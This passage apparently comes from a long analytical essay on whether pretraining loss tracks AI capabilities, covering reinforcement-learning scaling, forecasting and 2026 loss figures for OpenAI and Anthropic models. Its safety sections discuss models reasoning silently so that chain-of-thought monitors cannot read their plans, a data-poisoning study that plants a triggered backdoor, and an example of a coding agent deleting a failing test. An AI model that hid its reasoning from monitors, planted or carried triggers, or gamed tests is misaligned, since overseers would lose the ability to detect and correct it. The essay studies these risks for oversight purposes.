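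These results are consistent with those of Yue and colleagues. A move with a probability of 4% has a 99.5% chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts, so pass@128 would count it as something the model could already do. The disagreement is partly about how rare a success can be before it stops counting as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

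The distinction matters less for long tasks, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If a task needs ten unusual steps and reinforcement learning raises the probability of each from 5% to 90%, the chance of completing the task rises from about 1 in 10 trillion to 35%. The base model could already produce each step, but no one testing it would have seen it complete the task.

A high pass@256 is also hard to use without a way to recognise the correct attempt. A programmer with good tests can find the one working program among 256, but someone asking for a business plan or a research idea usually has no reliable way to pick the best answer. For them, the higher pass@1 is a real gain in ability, regardless of its source.

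### Do better base models gain more?

If reinforcement learning mainly draws out what pretraining put in, its results should depend on the base model. They do, but they also depend on how much reinforcement learning the developer does and how well. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study this stage. They found that a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve as training continues:

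R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

- R is the success rate after an amount C of computing power.
- R₀ is the success rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited training.
- M is the amount of computing power that achieves half of the possible gain.
- B determines how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 61%, M is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model reaches about 41% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 57% after 20,000 and 61% after 200,000, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds only about 3 points. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the curve closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

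A larger model had a higher ceiling, which supports Pachocki's view. But the ceiling also changed when the base model stayed the same, and no measurement of the base model could have predicted that change. The software that generates a model's attempts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities. Reducing this mismatch by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

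Khatri and colleagues found that planning the order of training problems mostly changed how fast a model improved and had little effect on its ceiling. This doesn't settle the argument about curricula, because they measured average success rather than which problems a model can solve given many attempts.

The amount of reinforcement learning can also grow quickly from a small base. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased the computing power it used for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Those two models differ by 0.002 in loss and 6.5 points on AECI.

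Shen and colleagues connected the two stages directly. They pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Their results over 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning follow this formula:

score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C*)

L is the pretraining loss, and C is the amount of compute used for reinforcement learning. C* is a fixed reference value of C, so f(L) is the score of a model with pretraining loss L when C = C*. The slope g is the number of points a model gains from each tenfold increase in C.

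Models with lower loss tended to score higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score had a magnitude of 0.93 with little reinforcement learning and 0.99 with the most. Loss predicted the scores after extensive reinforcement learning better than the scores just before it. Models pretrained on more text also tended to have a steeper slope, with a correlation of 0.84. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in 14 snapshots of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, so the relation isn't limited to chess.

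This is good evidence for Pachocki's view, but it also explains the reversal between GPT-4.5 and o3. Suppose two base models would score 50% and 40% after the reference amount of reinforcement learning, and gain 8 and 6 points from each tenfold increase. If the better model gets only a hundredth of that amount while the other gets all of it, the better model scores 34%, below the other's 40%. Loss therefore predicts the result only if we also know how much reinforcement learning each model received.

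The formula also describes only small models trained on the same kind of data with one method, and it stops working as scores approach the top of a test. MiMo's weaker model gained more from reinforcement learning than the stronger one, 17.0 points against 14.2, despite the smaller budget. This was a single test, and the weaker model had more room to improve on it, but the result shows that better base models don't always gain more points.

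Shen and colleagues also calculated the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from about 20% when the optimal model had 50 million parameters to 28% when it had 680 million. If this holds for much larger models, developers with bigger budgets should devote a larger share of their compute to reinforcement learning, which base-model loss does not measure.

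## Does loss track the capabilities that matter for safety?

Loss tracks some of these capabilities better than others. It best tracks a model's ability to reason without writing the reasoning down, an ability that worries people who oversee AI agents.

### Unwritten reasoning

Most current models write out their working in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If a coding agent writes that it can't fix a bug and will delete the failing test instead, a second model that reads the chain of thought can stop it. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the chain of thought can work far better than watching only a model's actions and outputs. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend investing in the method but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

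Monitoring a model's written reasoning could fail if the model learns to do the relevant thinking silently, without writing it down. If a harmful plan would take a person 30 minutes to work out, a model that can silently do only what takes a person three minutes has to write most of the plan down, where a monitor can read it. Once a model can do all 30 minutes' worth silently, it doesn't have to write any of the plan down.

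OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how pretraining, model architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-written data affect this kind of oversight. Jeffrey Wang and four colleagues led the study, and Pachocki was one of its senior authors. They used two stand-ins for how hard a model is to monitor:

- how capable the model is when it can't write out its reasoning
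- how well it can control what appears in its chain of thought.

In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the LessWrong contributor draganover (2026) found that lower base-model perplexity was associated with better unwritten reasoning. Part of the evidence is a comparison of base models' perplexities with their time horizons without a chain of thought. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. draganover also collected results from several sources and found a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the fine-tuned model can do without written reasoning.

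Loss is partly a test of unwritten reasoning, because the model has to predict each token directly, without writing out intermediate steps. If a held-out page contains "37 × 24 = 888" and the model hasn't memorised the answer, it can give "888" a high probability only by doing the multiplication inside its layers. Loss doesn't test planning over thousands of tokens in the same way.

The correlation alone would be weaker evidence, because newer and larger models have lower loss and are also better at most other things. A better test would turn off written reasoning and compare finished models whose base models have almost the same loss, such as GPT-4o and o3. If loss tracks capability, most of o3's 18-point lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should disappear.

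Loss can also miss changes in unwritten reasoning. The OpenAI study found that some architecture changes also improve unwritten reasoning, and draganover argues that these improvements can add to those from lower perplexity. One example is a looped transformer, which passes its internal results through the same layers several times before producing a token, so it does more unwritten computation with the same number of parameters. Press reports describe GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer. If looping helps unwritten reasoning more than it helps prediction of ordinary text, two models with equal loss could differ in how much reasoning they can do without writing it down.

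The study's other proxy, a model's control over its chain of thought, depends on later training. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can both increase this control without necessarily changing the base model's loss. A developer who tracked only loss would therefore see one way models are becoming harder to monitor but miss this one.

OpenAI calls both stand-ins imperfect. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write its reasoning down, especially if its training rewards that. But based on the two results together, Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

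This makes loss useful for safety regardless of how well it predicts benchmark scores. A sharp fall in loss is a reason to check whether reading a model's chain of thought still works, even if its benchmark scores have barely changed.

### Hazardous knowledge

Loss tracks knowledge much less well when that knowledge makes up only a small part of the training text. The clearest demonstration is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove dual-use biology (material useful both for legitimate research and for making weapons).

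The filtered models scored close to chance on proxy tests of knowledge about biological threats, but did about as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tests. The experiment therefore produced pairs of models that had nearly the same general ability but differed greatly in one ability that matters for safety.

Filtering would barely change general loss because few tokens depend on the missing knowledge, as with the rare skill in the earlier example. If one held-out token in 10,000 depends on that knowledge, and filtering raises the loss on those tokens by 1 nat, the average rises by 0.0001 nats. A developer could offset that by adding about 0.2% more training text. The share of tokens and the 1-nat rise are invented, but even if ten times as many tokens were affected, the average would rise by only 0.001 nats.

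A real filter also removes some harmless biology, which might raise the loss on ordinary biology papers a little. Nobody could tell from the overall average whether that had happened or whether the model was slightly worse at something else.

For models trained on similar, unfiltered text, loss is probably a reasonable guide to hazardous knowledge. Trivia scores follow loss closely among such models, and there is no obvious reason why facts about pathogens should be different. Loss is a poor guide when developers filter hazardous material out of the training data, because the model then knows less about hazards than its loss suggests. Differences in training data are also the usual reason that loss fails to track other abilities. If a developer instead added a large collection of specialist biology papers, the model would know more about hazards than its loss suggests.

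O'Brien and colleagues also tested how easily further training could restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was over ten times better than existing safeguards that developers add after pretraining. This resistance matters for open-weight models because anyone can retrain them. Two models might score equally badly on a test of hazardous biology even though one could relearn the subject with far less training, and neither the test score nor the held-out loss would show which one.

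However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. General ability therefore matters even in a model without hazardous knowledge, because a more capable model can do more with what it looks up. Loss gives some indication of how well a model could use a dangerous document, but very little indication of whether the model already knows its contents.

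### Planted behaviour

A model can also have a behaviour that appears only when its input contains a particular trigger. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to add to the training text to plant such a behaviour. They tested a harmless one, in which the model produced gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

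About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of its training data. It presumably also had the lowest held-out loss, but this did not protect it.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the training tokens. Ordinary held-out text doesn't contain the trigger, so a held-out average measures only the model's normal behaviour. If poisoned documents appeared in the held-out set in the same proportion, a change of 10 nats on every one of their tokens would move the average by 0.000016 nats. The average would also move in the wrong direction, falling very slightly because a model that has learned the planted behaviour predicts the poisoned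 documents better.

Souly and colleagues used perplexity to check whether their attack had worked. They measured how random the model's responses were with and without the trigger, and a successful attack produced a large difference. They could do this because they knew the trigger, whereas a developer looking for an unknown trigger doesn't know which text to measure.

### Rare outputs

Dangerous outputs can be rare even when nobody planted them. A model that normally refuses a request might still comply once in a million attempts, which matters if it answers a hundred million requests a day.

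Held-out loss may barely change when a model becomes much more likely to give a harmful answer. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer to some question rises from one in a billion to one in 10,000, with the extra probability taken proportionally from all the other answers. The harmful answer is now 100,000 times as likely, but the total loss on an ordinary answer rises by only 0.0001 nats, spread over all its tokens. This is because log loss depends on the probability the model gives to the text that was actually written, which has fallen by only 0.01%.

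In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated, for each question in a test set, the probability that the model would produce some unwanted behaviour. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities, rather than the average, grows as the number of questions increases.

Their method converts each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

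The score rises as p rises. Among the riskiest questions, the highest score tends to increase by a constant amount each time the number of questions is multiplied by ten. Testers can therefore measure this increase on a small set of questions and extrapolate to a much larger set. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Number of questions | −ln p for the riskiest question | Chance of the unwanted behaviour |
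| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20.7 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

Every tenfold increase in the number of questions cuts the middle column by a third, which adds 0.41 to the score. Someone who tested only 1,000 questions would have found none with more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour. If the trend in those results continues, a million user questions will include one that produces the behaviour about once in every 60 attempts.

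If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, the middle column is the model's total log loss on that text. So this method uses log loss, as held-out loss does, but measures it on harmful answers and keeps the extreme values that would be lost in an average.

Jones and colleagues forecast several kinds of behaviour this way, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions, for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. The forecasts depend on later questions resembling the test questions. An attacker who searches for a working prompt does not draw questions at random, and the method would miss a planted trigger that appears in none of the test questions.

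### Hacking and long autonomous work

The evidence connecting ability to loss is much weaker for hacking and long projects. Pachocki matches levels of loss on OpenAI's codebase with abilities that appeared at about the same time. The figures below are from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German account of the proposal.

| Base-model loss | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
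| --- | --- |
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful chains of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |

The mathematical case is the most persuasive. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to open problems began appearing one after another in a single thread on the company's internal chat. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research, possibly as early as 2027.

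But the table matches losses with abilities after the fact. The models below 0.8 are recent, and OpenAI has also been improving its reinforcement learning and agent software, so those improvements could account for much of the advance in cybersecurity. Pachocki expects more important abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which ones, and suspects nobody may be testing for them yet. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This lack of prediction is a serious weakness for anyone who needs to know when a model will be able to break into a company's network.

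Measures of general capability also haven't followed OpenAI's loss closely. Cotra and Denain estimate that the loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast as before. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The report describes a research note by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR, who see no matching break in either the ECI or METR's own capability index.

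Kinniment and colleagues hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model can improve at this, and so score higher on benchmarks, while its base-model loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have varied over time in how much they relied on this skill and how much on the strength of the base model, and neither index limits how much a model can write. The hypothesis fits the results on unwritten reasoning. If it is right, loss tracks what a model can do in a single step better than what it can do over many steps.

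How researchers measure loss gives another reason to expect this. The model predicts each token of a text that somebody else wrote, and even if it predicts one badly, it sees the correct token before predicting the next. An agent has to continue from its own earlier output, including its mistakes. If an agent trying to break into a server spends hours on a wrong idea, its success depends on noticing this and starting again. Finished code and published articles contain few examples of anyone doing that, so a model could be very good or very bad at it without much effect on its loss.

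On SWE-CoWork, a test of coding agents that KIberblick describes, the best agents passed nearly two thirds of the individual checks but completed only 8 of the 101 tasks. Errors multiply over a long task, as in the earlier 200-step example, so even with a good measure of success on the parts, we still need a way to convert it into a chance of finishing the whole task.

The most direct evidence on long software tasks is the earlier MiMo result, in which reinforcement learning raised two models' DeepSWE scores by 14 and 17 points without any change in their base models. It is less certain that reinforcement learning improves models' ability to carry out cyberattacks in the same way. But cyberattacks also involve writing code, running it and reacting to the result, and a program can often check whether they succeeded. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with these features.

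### Loss on specialist text

If a change affects only a small share of the text, developers can measure loss on that text separately. In the filtered biology example, average loss over all the text rose by 0.0001 nats, but loss on the affected tokens rose by 1 nat. A set of 100,000 such tokens could detect a far smaller change, since the standard error would be about 0.003 nats under the assumptions used earlier for the Pile.

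The Frontier Model Forum lists perplexity on scientific, technical or other specialist text among the measures developers can use to compare a new model with older ones. Its advantage is that developers can use it partway through training. A half-trained model may fail every question on a virology test, partly because it hasn't yet learned to answer questions, but its loss on virology papers falls steadily throughout training. Developers can compare that loss with an earlier model's at the same stage and decide whether the new model needs closer testing.

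Ivanov's measurements give some idea of how much specialist loss could add. Models' losses on the web, code and miscellaneous mixtures correlated strongly, but losses on the nine individual datasets in those mixtures sometimes correlated less strongly. Loss on a narrow set of text can therefore carry information that loss on a broad one lacks, although some of the disagreement may be noise or quirks of one source.

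OpenAI's published curve is a specialist loss, since it comes entirely from code, and this may make it more relevant to AI research than loss on web pages. It also led to the objection that recent models may do well on it only because developers now train them on more code. Ivanov's results suggest that this matters little for open-weight models. But a model that gets better at code through more training on code has still improved, and someone worried about hacking wants to know that. The objection is stronger against using the curve as a measure of general intelligence.

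Specialist loss still measures how well a model predicts documents about a subject, which is different from how much it would help someone act. The Frontier Model Forum gives practical laboratory skill as an example of an obstacle to making a biological weapon. Much of that skill may never appear in papers, and a model could predict an article's methods section very well without being able to tell a beginner why an experiment keeps failing. To find out whether a model can give that kind of help, developers have to ask it to solve such problems, or run a trial comparing beginners who have the model with beginners who have only the usual resources.

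The method also can't be used for a danger that nobody has thought of, because someone has to choose the text. For planted behaviour, that text is the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Specialist loss is measured on the base model, so it doesn't include whatever reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning add later. The Frontier Model Forum advises assessing new abilities such as computer use and extended reasoning separately, even when a model looks weaker on the usual benchmarks.

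Even a good specialist measure becomes harder to interpret as a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. Far below that level, a small improvement over an older, safe model is little cause for concern. Close to it, the Frontier Model Forum warns, a small improvement on a benchmark may be meaningful progress towards the threshold, and comparison with older models becomes less reliable. The same is probably true of loss, since benchmark scores can climb steeply as loss falls by a few hundredths of a nat. A developer could sensibly use a drop in loss on virology or exploit code to decide when to begin expensive tests, but it would be very risky to skip those tests because the loss had barely moved.

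## How well has loss served forecasters?

Forecasters have predicted the loss of future models fairly well when they knew how a developer would train them. They have done much worse at predicting what a model with a given loss could do or when such a model would arrive.

### Extrapolating from GPT-3

The writer Gwern Branwen made an early attempt in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI published GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers had fitted their models' losses with this formula:

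L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the amount of computation used for training, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a whole day. GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73 nats per token. With 1,000 times as much computation, the formula gives 1.24. Branwen thought a model with that loss would still be worse than people at predicting text. But GPT-3 could already learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and he expected another large drop in loss to bring more abilities of that kind.

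That expectation proved right. The figure of 1.24 is harder to check, because OpenAI has published GPT-4's loss only on its own code. Extrapolating the formula that far was also risky, because it lets the loss fall to zero.

By 2023, OpenAI was including a floor in its loss forecasts. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss on internal code, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of the computing power to predict how many problems GPT-4 would solve on part of HumanEval, a programming test. Conditions were favourable because OpenAI trained the small models in the same way as the large one, and the small models could already solve some of the problems. Kaplan considers loss an excellent tool for this kind of research.

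### Human-level prediction

Models passed human-level loss early and with little attention, although it looks like a natural milestone for forecasters. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments. In the first, people read part of a web page and guessed the next token. In the second, they saw two candidate tokens and judged how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers used the judgements from the second experiment to estimate human perplexity, since nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens. In both experiments, people did worse than even Ada, a small version of GPT-3.

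Ada was far worse than people at answering questions or writing a coherent page. It beat them at prediction because much of the loss depends on details that people barely notice, such as whether a writer will use "which" or "that", or how often a comma follows "however". People who practised for months would probably improve. Still, knowing that a model predicted text as well as a human turned out to be almost no help in judging whether it could do a human's work.

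### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's *The Direct Approach* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) avoided this problem by comparing models with a perfect predictor instead of with people. It estimated how much text a judge would need to read to tell a model's writing from a human's. The argument goes like this:

1. A scaling law predicts the loss of some future model. Subtracting the entropy of the text leaves the model's own error, d, in nats per token.
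2. A judge reads a text that either a person or the model wrote. After each token, an ideal judge compares the probability of that token under human writing with its probability under the model, and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running total. If a person wrote the text, the total rises by d per token on average.
3. The judge stops when the total is high enough. Starting from even odds, being 90% sure means odds of 9 to 1, so the total has to reach ln 9, or 2.2 nats. That takes about 2.2/d tokens.
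4. Real judges use the evidence less efficiently, so they need more text by some factor s.
5. If the judge would need more text than a whole scientific paper contains, the model can write papers that experts can't tell from human ones. It can then presumably do the research that goes into them.
6. The scaling law converts the required d into computing power, and forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms convert the computing power into a date.

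In short:

tokens needed = s × 2.2 / d

The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier scaling-law example has a d of 0.25, so an ideal judge needs about nine tokens. If real judges are 50 times less efficient (an invented figure), they need about 450 tokens, or roughly a page. For a paper of 10,000 tokens, d has to fall to 0.011. According to the same scaling law, that takes about 36,000 times the parameters and 36,000 times the text. The training run would use nearly 10^33 operations and 50 quadrillion tokens, far more text than people have ever written.

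The answer depends heavily on several assumptions. Because d is 0.011, misestimating the entropy by 0.01 would either nearly double the model's true error or almost eliminate it, and separate fits of the scaling law give entropy estimates that differ by more than that. No one had measured s precisely either. The method also assumes that the scaling law holds over nine more orders of magnitude of computing power.

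Barnett and Besiroglu intended the result as an upper bound, because a model doesn't have to imitate people perfectly to do their work. The bound has turned out to be very loose. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. According to 机器之心, Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That is about ten million times fewer than in the example.

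Better methods explain only part of the gap. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44 times. Developers' private methods have presumably improved faster, but hardly by a factor of millions. Most of the gap exists because models learned to do research mathematics without first learning to imitate human text almost perfectly.

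With its default settings, Epoch AI's interactive version of the model gave a median date of around 2033 for AI that transforms the economy. It is too early to score that forecast, and it may turn out to be reasonable. But most of the progress in the model comes from falling loss, and the model leaves out the reinforcement learning and long reasoning that produced much of the progress since 2024, so even a correct date would be weak evidence for the method.

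### The flat years

OpenAI's losses on its internal code show how badly a forecaster could have gone wrong by watching loss alone. The table gives approximate losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from Aubard (2026), *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, and more precise ones for later models from 机器之心.

| Model | Date | Base-model loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
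| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

The loss fell by less than 0.01 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3, even though reinforcement learning was quickly making OpenAI's models more capable. Anyone who had seen only the loss figures in April 2025 would have concluded that OpenAI had stalled, apart from one large and expensive model, GPT-4.5. They would have been right only about pretraining. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, describes it as common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years.

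Epoch AI examined four measures of capability over this period. Three, including ECI and time horizons, began rising faster at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which uses a set of programming tasks called WeirdML, rose at a steady rate. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't targeted such conditions in their reinforcement learning. This fits the view that post-training caused the acceleration, but Epoch AI notes that developers also started using more computing power at run time in the same months, so the causes are hard to separate.

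Raschka takes OpenAI's chart as confirmation that pretraining never reached a plateau. That is clearly right for 2026. For 2023 to 2025, it depends on how much weight to give GPT-4.5, which shows that OpenAI could still lower its loss by training a larger model. But Mowshowitz considers GPT-5.2's loss little different from GPT-4's, so for most of that time OpenAI wasn't releasing models with better pretraining, whether or not it could have.

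Anthropic's losses, also reported by 机器之心, changed more smoothly. Anthropic measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two series are comparable.

| Model | Date | Base-model loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
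| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic had an internal model in August with almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which it released that autumn. A forecaster who relies on released models may therefore be a month or more behind. This lag mattered little in the years when loss was flat, but at OpenAI's recent pace, loss falls by about 0.013 nats a month, which is more than the total change between GPT-4 and o3.

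### The break in 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series, leaving out the internal model. The first line starts in 2022 and falls by 0.022 nats a year. It meets the second in February 2026, after which the fall is 0.156 nats a year, or 7.1 times as steep. Between February and November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.12 on the second line. It would have fallen by about 0.02 if the first line had continued.

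The direction of the change is clear, but its size is uncertain because the fit estimates the starting level, both slopes and the date of the break from only 13 models. Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of between four and ten times.

The estimated acceleration also depends heavily on which models we count. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, from 2026, has a loss similar to that of GPT-4.5, from February 2025. The first part of the steep fall therefore only brought OpenAI's newer models back to a loss that a bigger model had already reached. If we count only models that set a new low, loss fell by about 0.018 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is nearly a fourfold acceleration.

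Anthropic's acceleration is smaller still. Its loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then about twice as fast, by 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November 2026. The best released model, Fable 5.2, has a loss 0.013 below Mythos Preview's, which is only about half of the total fall to the internal model. According to Techkoll, METR also sees a faster fall at Anthropic in 2026 but a less distinct one, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

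The break in OpenAI's loss, whatever its size, has no counterpart in the measures of capability. On Anthropic's version of ECI, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127, o3 scored 149 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. The index rose by 24 points a year between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss fell by 0.002, and by 17 points a year between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, while the loss fell by 0.141. Anyone who had used loss to predict which period would bring faster progress on this index would have picked the wrong one.

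At Anthropic, improvements in loss and scores sped up together. Its models' scores rose 22 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5 and 39 points a year from Fable 5 to the internal model of November 2026, though ending with an unreleased model exaggerates the second figure. But the score gain that came with a given drop in loss changed within a few months. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, while Fable 5.2 scored 4.8 points more than Fable 5.1 with a loss 0.011 lower.

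The index may understate recent progress, since a point on it need not represent the same amount of ability at 170 as at 130. As described earlier, METR's researchers also suspect that some gains come from making better use of long outputs, which both ECI and METR's index allow. If so, a better base model might reach the same score with shorter outputs. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the company's general index, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, but used fewer tokens. On a separate index of coding agents, it scored two points higher with a third of the tokens. This is only weak evidence that the missing acceleration showed up as shorter outputs instead of higher scores, because it covers one pair of models and reinforcement learning can also teach a model to be brief.

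### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

The most alarming explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. If so, the steep line might be the start of a feedback loop, with models helping researchers design better models. The best direct evidence that newer models help more comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and asked them to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

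That pilot covers one small, well-defined task, and a script's speed is easy to measure. Most pretraining research is slower and more expensive to test. The timing also fits this explanation poorly. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI must have settled the design of the first models on the steep line before 2026, when AI assistance was weaker. AI assistance could have contributed more to later models.

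The companies have better evidence, but most outsiders can't examine it. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Even with that evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

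People have also pointed to a second acceleration in ECI as a sign that AI is speeding up research. The blogger nostalgebraist disputes this in a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which looks at each developer separately. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, so the industry as a whole never sped up twice. On this reading, Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI, and coding agents need not have contributed. The data for individual developers are sparse, but the argument shows that one company's catching up can easily be mistaken for a general acceleration.

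gw explains the break in OpenAI's loss in much the same way. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years' worth of ordinary human research, and then made several quick increases in scale because it had far more computing power than its earlier models had used. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for such a sequence. gw calls this the null hypothesis and criticises Cotra and Denain for leaving it out.

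This seems the best explanation for most of the break. It accounts for the break's date, the flat years before it, and the smaller change at Anthropic, which had no comparable backlog. OpenAI also described GPT-6 Astra at launch as the product of years of research and big bets in pretraining, though a launch announcement isn't strong evidence. The average pace fits too. Loss fell by about 0.041 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, so the whole series could be steady progress that OpenAI delivered late.

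The two explanations imply different trends for 2027, and a few more models should be enough to tell which is right. If OpenAI has been working through a backlog of old ideas and spare computing power, the loss should start to fall more slowly once the backlog is used up. If AI assistance is the main cause, the loss should keep falling at the same pace or faster.

A third explanation, raised earlier as an objection, is that developers now train their models on more code. Coding agents have become an important product, and Raschka lists the share of code in the training text among the things pretraining teams adjust. Patel and Han's results make this explanation more plausible because they suggest that changes in data have driven much of the progress in pretraining. Patel and Han compared their models by benchmark scores instead of loss because the models' training data differed.

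Artificial Analysis' scores also slightly support the idea that more training on code made the line steeper, since GPT-6 Astra gained two points on the coding index and didn't gain on the general one. But two points is a small gain, and OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, so its progress wasn't limited to programming. More training on code may have contributed without being the main cause. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same models' losses on ordinary prose.

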